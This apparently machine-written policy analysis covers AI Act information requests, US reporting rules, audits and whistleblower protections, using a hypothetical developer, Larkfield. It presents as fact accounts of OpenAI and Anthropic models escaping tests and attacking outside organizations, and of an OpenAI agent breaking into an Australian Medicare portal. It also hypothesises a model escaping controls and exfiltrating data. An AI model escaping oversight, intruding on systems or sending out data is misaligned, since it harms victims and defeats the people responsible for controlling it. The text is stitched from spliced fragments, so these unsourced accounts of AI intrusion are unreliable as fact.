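| The information must be necessary | Yes, under the Act itself | Whether "strictly necessary" in Article 78 is a tougher test |
| A company can challenge the demand in court | Probably | Whether it can do so before the Commission imposes a fine |

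The rule on stating a purpose should also apply to Article 91 requests, because Article 91 closely follows the wording of the competition regulation, which also requires officials to state the legal basis, the purpose, the information sought and the deadline. But a competition request concerns a suspected infringement, while an Article 91 request may only check compliance. If the Commission suspects no infringement, a court could not require it to name one, but could still require it to name the duty it is checking and the model concerned.

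The right to challenge a request in court before being fined is less certain. Competition law distinguishes a simple request from a binding decision, and a binding decision must mention the company's right to court review. Article 91 provides for only one kind of request and does not mention review. Companies can ask EU courts to annul only acts with binding legal effects. An Article 91 request seems to qualify, because ignoring it can lead to a fine, but the Commission could argue that Larkfield should wait and challenge the fine.

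Going to court does not normally suspend the duty to answer, and a ruling can take years. HeidelbergCement won five years after the Commission sent its questionnaire, and by then the Commission had dropped the cement investigation. To get a result in time, a developer would need to ask for emergency relief, as Meta did, or persuade officials to narrow the request.

### Systemic risk instead of national security

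The Commission could not simply copy the American catch-all clause about national security, because the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The AI Act also does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. If Larkfield built a version of Lark 2 for the French army alone, the Commission would have little basis for asking how soldiers used it. The ordinary version would remain covered because hospitals and banks buy it. France could question Larkfield about either version under its own laws.

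The Act instead gives developers extra duties if their models pose systemic risk. It defines this as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, because of either the model's reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products and services that depend on the model.

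This definition identifies the source of the danger more clearly than "national security" does. It clearly covers a question about whether Lark 2 can help design a pathogen, but not one about why Larkfield refused the American army's contract terms, because the refusal is not a risk created by the model's abilities. But "society as a whole" is so broad that it could cover a question about how many office jobs Lark 3 might replace, which had only a weak link to national defense under the American statute.

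The definition can also be too narrow, because it depends on how a model compares with the most advanced ones. A small model that helped criminals spread a computer worm might be dangerous without having high-impact capabilities.

The Act's threshold of 10^25 operations at least lets developers tell fairly easily whether the extra duties are likely to apply. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that it can also designate other models based on criteria such as test results, number of users and access to tools. The voluntary Code of Practice names four risks that its signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

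Article 91 probably protects developers more than the definition of systemic risk does. Even if that definition covered lost office jobs, the Commission would have to explain how Larkfield's answer would help it assess compliance with a particular duty, a requirement the American clause did not contain.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission had an early opportunity to use these powers after the breaches of summer 2026. In October, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on how the models had reached the internet and attacked other organizations, and whether any victims were based in the EU, according to Stanciuc, who cites Bloomberg. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

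The companies' best defense is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Some lawyers therefore doubt that the Act applies to an escape that happened during a test.

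The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that a test falls into this category once the model starts attacking real organizations. This argument seems weak because the Act uses the phrase for temporary tests that a developer deliberately conducts outside a laboratory or simulation, and a developer whose model breaks out of a simulation did not plan to test it outside.

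The Commission has a better argument if the developer sells the model. Suppose Lark 2 was already on the market when it escaped during a test by Larkfield. The exemption would not apply, because it covers only testing before release. Now suppose Lark 3 escapes during a test in June and Larkfield releases it in September. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. The escape is obvious evidence of such a risk, so the Commission could ask how Larkfield took it into account before the release. If Larkfield scrapped Lark 3 instead, the exemption would be much harder to overcome.

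Even a developer with a good claim to the exemption would probably have to answer some questions. The Commission cannot tell whether the exemption applies without knowing which model escaped and whether customers were already using it. Asking for those facts would meet the test in the Meta case, because the Commission could reasonably suppose that they would help.

OpenAI could also argue against a fine for the Hugging Face breach itself because it disclosed the breach in July, before the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2. The Commission could reply that the duties had applied since August 2025, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains. OpenAI's timing argument would not help a company that gave a misleading answer in October, because the power to fine was in force by then.

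By December 6 the Commission had not opened the formal investigations it was reportedly preparing. Opening an investigation would not establish that either company broke the law. The Commission could still close the case without a fine, and could reopen it later if it found that a company had given incomplete or misleading answers.

### What Larkfield could decline to answer

Suppose the Commission sends Larkfield seven questions to check whether it properly assessed Lark 2's risks:

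| Question or demand | Could Larkfield decline? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What did Lark 2 score on your hacking tests? | No | Larkfield must document its tests |
| Attach your existing estimates of when a model will reach your third hacking tier. | Probably not | They may show how it assesses risk |
| Estimate how likely Lark 3 is to find unknown flaws unaided. | Probably, if it has no estimate | The link to Lark 2's compliance is weak |
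| Why did you break the law by letting Lark 2 escape? | Yes | The answer would admit a violation |
| Send every email since 2020 that mentions "risk". | Probably in part | Many emails predate Lark 2 |
| What did your outside lawyers in Brussels advise about this investigation? | Yes | Legal privilege |
| How does the French army use its special version? | Probably | The version is exclusively for defense |

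Larkfield could not refuse the first two demands by calling the answers trade secrets, because Article 78 protects secrets after a company hands them over. Legal privilege is also narrower than in the United States. In Commission competition investigations, it covers communications with independent lawyers qualified in Europe, but not with a company's own lawyers. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, Larkfield might have to give the Commission a memo from its general counsel in California that it could withhold from the FTC.

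The estimate for Lark 3 is the hardest to classify. If Larkfield has signed the Code of Practice, it has promised to estimate when its models will reach higher risk tiers, and the Commission can ask for those estimates when checking whether the company is keeping that promise. If Larkfield has not signed, the Commission would have to explain why it needed a new forecast about Lark 3 to judge the company's compliance. That would be difficult before training begins but easier once Larkfield has notified the Commission that Lark 3 will cross the threshold. Larkfield could also invoke freedom of expression under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but judges would ask whether the demand was proportionate rather than apply the American tests for compelled speech.

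Larkfield should say which questions it is declining and why. If it left out the forecast without saying so, the Commission could treat the whole reply as incomplete and propose a fine. If Larkfield had no estimate and no reliable method for making one, saying so would count as a complete answer, though the Commission might then ask how Larkfield was planning its safeguards.

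## Cost, government capacity and the accuracy of answers

A developer can answer a lawful request in full and still leave officials poorly informed. Its staff may have had too little time to prepare the answer properly, or the agency may have too few people to read it. Some answers also mislead without containing any false statements.

### How much work the 2024 rule involved

When the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in 2024, it estimated in the Federal Register that they would take a total of 5,000 hours a year across all companies. It estimated that 15 or fewer companies would report, and the average hours per company depend heavily on that number.

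| Companies covered | Hours per company each year | Hours per company each quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 333 | 83 |
| 10 | 500 | 125 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 250 |

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, arrived at the same 333 hours and, after asking its members, said this was too low. It gave no figure of its own but listed five groups that would have to contribute: the teams that run the computers, build the models, test them and forecast customers' demand for computing, and the lawyers who advise them. Divided among those groups, 83 hours a quarter is less than 17 hours each, or about two working days. Larkfield's testers might manage that if they had tested nothing new, but they could hardly write up a full round of red-team tests and answer follow-up questions in two days.

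The rounds of correction and clarification, with their short deadlines, would have added to the work. Suppose Larkfield spends 150 hours on its first answers, 40 on each of two corrections, and 20 on a clarification. The total of 250 hours would match the department's estimate per company if the rule covers five companies, but would be three times the estimate if it covers 15.

Larkfield could not have budgeted for this, because the questions were open-ended. One extra question, such as a request for every test in which a model tried to copy itself, might take longer to answer than the rest of the questionnaire. Later quarters should have been easier, since a company with nothing new to report could have said so.

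The money is a minor issue for companies of this size. At $300 an hour, 1,000 hours cost $300,000. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be 0.3 percent of the cost of a $1 billion training run. Expert time is much scarcer. If Larkfield has six people who can test whether a model helps with pathogens, and the report occupies two of them for a month, the company will test its next model later or less thoroughly. An agency that wants safer models should worry more about delayed or weaker testing than about the expense.

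### How often to report, and what

The Chamber wanted annual reports. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year and more time to answer. Either change would have reduced the work but given officials less warning.

Each notice under the proposal covered runs planned for the next six months. If Larkfield filed only every January 15, its notice would cover runs planned up to July 15. Larkfield could then approve a run in August, finish it in October and release the model in December, and officials would first read about it the following January. Filing twice a year would close the gap in coverage, but officials would still get no advance notice of a run that Larkfield approved and finished between filings.

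Chaudhry (2024) asked for more information in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. He wanted each company's first report to describe its past work and existing safeguards, and later reports to list any changes. That is sensible, because officials can't judge a planned training run without knowing how well the company protects its models.

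Chaudhry also wanted companies to report unforeseen dangerous abilities within a week, since important developments can happen in days. He meant abilities that nobody would reasonably expect from the company's planned activities. That is hard to judge, because a company that had predicted "significant gains in many areas" could claim that nothing surprised it, and so could report less by making vaguer forecasts. It would be better to require notice whenever a model reaches a new danger tier in the company's own safety framework, whether or not anyone expected it.

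OpenAI asked for standardized questions, which would let a company collect the answers as it worked and let officials compare companies. But if the questions never changed, developers would have little reason to report, or perhaps even test for, a danger missing from the form. A fixed set of core questions with a few new ones each time would keep most of the benefit.

Security practices and testing methods change slowly enough for an annual report. Developers would need to report training runs and new dangerous abilities as they occur, because an annual report could come too late. An agency that set separate schedules for these two kinds of information could require fewer hours of work than the 2024 proposal and still get earlier warning.

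### Whether anyone can use the answers

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, would be an obvious place to send technical answers. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If a skilled tester costs $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, the budget would cover 33 people and leave almost nothing for computing.

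Its leadership has also been unstable. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in. The center has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. Without them, outsiders have little way to tell whether the center makes good use of what developers give it.

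Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan in October to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. Some critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center attention and money, and both could happen. For a developer deciding how candid to be, the move makes it harder to know whether the reader is a technical expert or someone with a political interest in the answer.

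In June a House committee approved a bill by Representative Obernolte that would write the center into law and authorize its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The center would still need a separate appropriation, because authorizing money only permits Congress to spend it.

In California, reports go to a cybersecurity center within the Office of Emergency Services. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a secure portal that accepts reports from developers and the public. A hospital could therefore report an attack by Larkfield's model before Larkfield noticed it. The center's background suits it to assessing reports of hacking, but it would presumably need outside help to judge whether a model could assist with a pathogen. The EU's AI Office is better staffed, though its 40 safety staff have to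 evaluate models and investigate companies as well as read reports.

Officials can also overload themselves by asking for too much. Chaudhry wanted companies to hand over all the raw data from red-team tests. Suppose Larkfield runs 1,000 test sessions on one model and each produces 20,000 words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 1,333 hours to read them all, or about eight months of full-time work. It would be better for Larkfield to keep the records and let officials choose which to read. They could read every session that Larkfield marked as unusual and a random 5 percent of the rest. The random sample would take about 67 hours to read.

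### The Medicare portal breach

Early on June 19, 2026, an AI agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

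| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | June 19 to August 12 | Up to 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the government | August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | September 10 to 19 | 9 |

More than half of the 92 days may have passed before OpenAI knew what had happened. Its security team found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A reporting deadline would not have shortened this part of the delay, because such deadlines normally run from when the company discovers an incident or has reason to suspect one.

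A deadline could have shortened the second stage. New York's 72-hour limit would have cut it from 29 days to three if a similar rule had applied in Australia. The 15-day limit in California's SB 53 would have cut it by about half, but that law would probably not have covered a breach that injured nobody. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the breach and acknowledged that it should have handled its response better.

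The government caused the last delay itself. OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. in an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, first saw it almost 36 hours later during a daily check and did not confirm the weakness until September 15. OpenAI wrote that one of its models had made the server carry out instructions, and it offered a briefing. But it called the matter a "security vulnerability", so a busy analyst might have taken the email for a routine tip about a software flaw.

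OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, so the 92-day delay may have done little harm. The same delay could have been disastrous in a more damaging breach. An incident law should therefore require developers to monitor what their agents do on outside systems, and governments should give developers a point of contact that is staffed at all hours.

### How answers mislead

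The simplest way for a developer to avoid giving useful information is to be vague. It could truthfully say, "We conducted extensive testing and identified no unacceptable risks," without saying what it tested or what it would have considered unacceptable.

Precise numbers can mislead too if companies measure differently. Suppose a hacking test has 100 problems, and a model has a 10 percent chance of solving each one on any single attempt. If Larkfield allows one attempt per problem, the expected score is 10. If it allows ten and counts a problem as solved when any attempt succeeds, the chance of solving each problem is

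1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65,

so the expected score is 65. Officials who saw a 10 from Larkfield and a 65 from a rival might conclude that the rival's model was much more dangerous, when the two could be identical.

An average can hide the most important result. If Lark 2 gives dangerous help with a pathogen in three of 1,000 sessions, a company could accurately report a rate of 0.3 percent, or leave out the three sessions as anomalies. Chaudhry proposed requiring companies to report outliers and, where they can't share raw data, at least the range and distribution of results. This is one of his best suggestions, because it takes little extra work and a single case of dangerous help could be catastrophic.

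A company can also choose tests that its model is likely to pass. Larkfield might test an early version of Lark 2, give the testers only a few days, or use general software testers when the test needs virologists. Chaudhry proposed attaching an anonymous profile of each tester's expertise, experience and financial ties to the developer. Officials could then check, for example, whether anyone on the pathogen test had a biology degree.

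The most serious problem is that a reporting requirement may discourage a company from testing its models. Suppose a thorough test of whether Lark 3 can escape its controls costs $2 million. If the test finds nothing, Larkfield has spent the money and gained some reassurance, but if it finds a serious problem, the company must report it and may have to delay the model. A developer that cares mainly about its release date therefore has a reason to skip the test. Kolt and colleagues raised this objection to their own reporting scheme, and the economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell have made a similar argument about product risks in general.

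Stronger government powers increase the incentive not to test. The recommendations that the Governor of California announced in November would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI. Officials may well need such powers, but a developer that might lose a model because of a test result has more reason not to run the test. The practical answer is to require developers to run tests as well as report the results, but SB 53 mostly does not require testing. Similarly, OpenAI had a Medicare breach to disclose only because it searched the logs of its old runs.

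### Common formats

A standard form makes scores comparable only if it also specifies how to measure them. Since the late 1980s, American factories have reported their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the EPA on a common form, and the public can compare them. Reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, but part of the drop came from changes in how factories estimated or classified their waste, so the figures overstate the real improvement.

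If agencies asked AI developers only for "the hacking score", the same problem would arise. Their form would need to specify the model version, the number of attempts allowed, the tools provided and whether the safeguards were on. Agencies would also need to update the test as models improved, while keeping a few old questions to track the trend.

### Penalties for lying and protection for telling the truth

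Lying to a federal agency is already a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. These rules deter fabrication but allow honest forecasts that turn out wrong.

A penalty for false answers deters lying only if someone can discover the lie. Despite existing penalties, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the excess emissions by measuring cars on the road, and the company later paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion. An AI agency similarly needs some way to check results itself, even if it does so only occasionally.

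Reducing penalties for companies that come forward can produce a great deal of information. American chemical law requires companies to tell the EPA when they learn that a substance may pose a substantial risk. In 1991 the agency offered to cap fines for companies that searched their files for anything they should already have reported, and they sent in more than 10,000 studies. The duty to report had worked poorly until then, since so many studies had gone unreported.

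The best-known example of protected reporting is in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration started a safety reporting program in 1975 but soon recognized that people would hesitate to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them, and pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid having their license suspended. Aviation workers have since filed well over a million reports.

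That is good evidence that people report more when they trust the recipient. It is weaker evidence about AI companies, because a pilot who reports a missed instruction gives up nothing of commercial value, while Larkfield could lose a product. It is also unclear from the number of reports how many incidents went unreported. Still, an AI law could separate the roles in the same way, with one office collecting reports of near misses and another imposing penalties.

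### Audits

The reliability of an audit depends on the auditor's incentives. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked part of their work. Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The randomly assigned auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

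This unusually strong evidence counts against letting AI developers hire their own auditors, as the FRONTIER Act would. Congress could improve the bill by having the government assign auditors randomly and pay them from a fee on developers. There may be too few qualified AI auditors for random assignment to work well at first, but the government could still pay them and recheck a sample of their work.

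Two California laws lay the groundwork for a market in AI auditing, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit. According to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, the state must set criteria for independent verification organizations by May 1, 2027, and the register of AI auditors starts in 2029. Moses also argues that developers' own risk reports consistently understate threats. A short forum post can't establish so broad a claim, though Cotra's view that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its own threshold for AI-driven progress gives it some support.

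### Whistleblowers

Employees know about tests that a report doesn't mention and about colleagues who disagreed with its conclusions. Chaudhry wanted a confidential channel for them to tell the government about these directly. He pointed out that it would help even when a company was honest, because researchers can reasonably disagree about what a result means and the official report may contain only one view.

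Evidence from corporate fraud supports him. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 percent. In health care, where employees who report fraud against the government can receive part of the money it recovers, they exposed 41 percent. Employees fear retaliation so much that protection alone may persuade few of them to report fraud, and a reward seems to help.

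SB 53's whistleblower protections cover a fairly small group: employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

Suppose an engineer who maintains Larkfield's computing cluster notices that Lark 3 is sending data to an unknown server. Assessing safety risks is not her job, so SB 53 might not protect her if she told the state. California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reasonably believed that Larkfield was breaking the law, but she may not know whether an escape that has hurt nobody is illegal. An outside contractor who saw the same traffic would have even less protection. Lawmakers could fix this by protecting anyone who works on a developer's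 models or systems and reports a serious danger in good faith.
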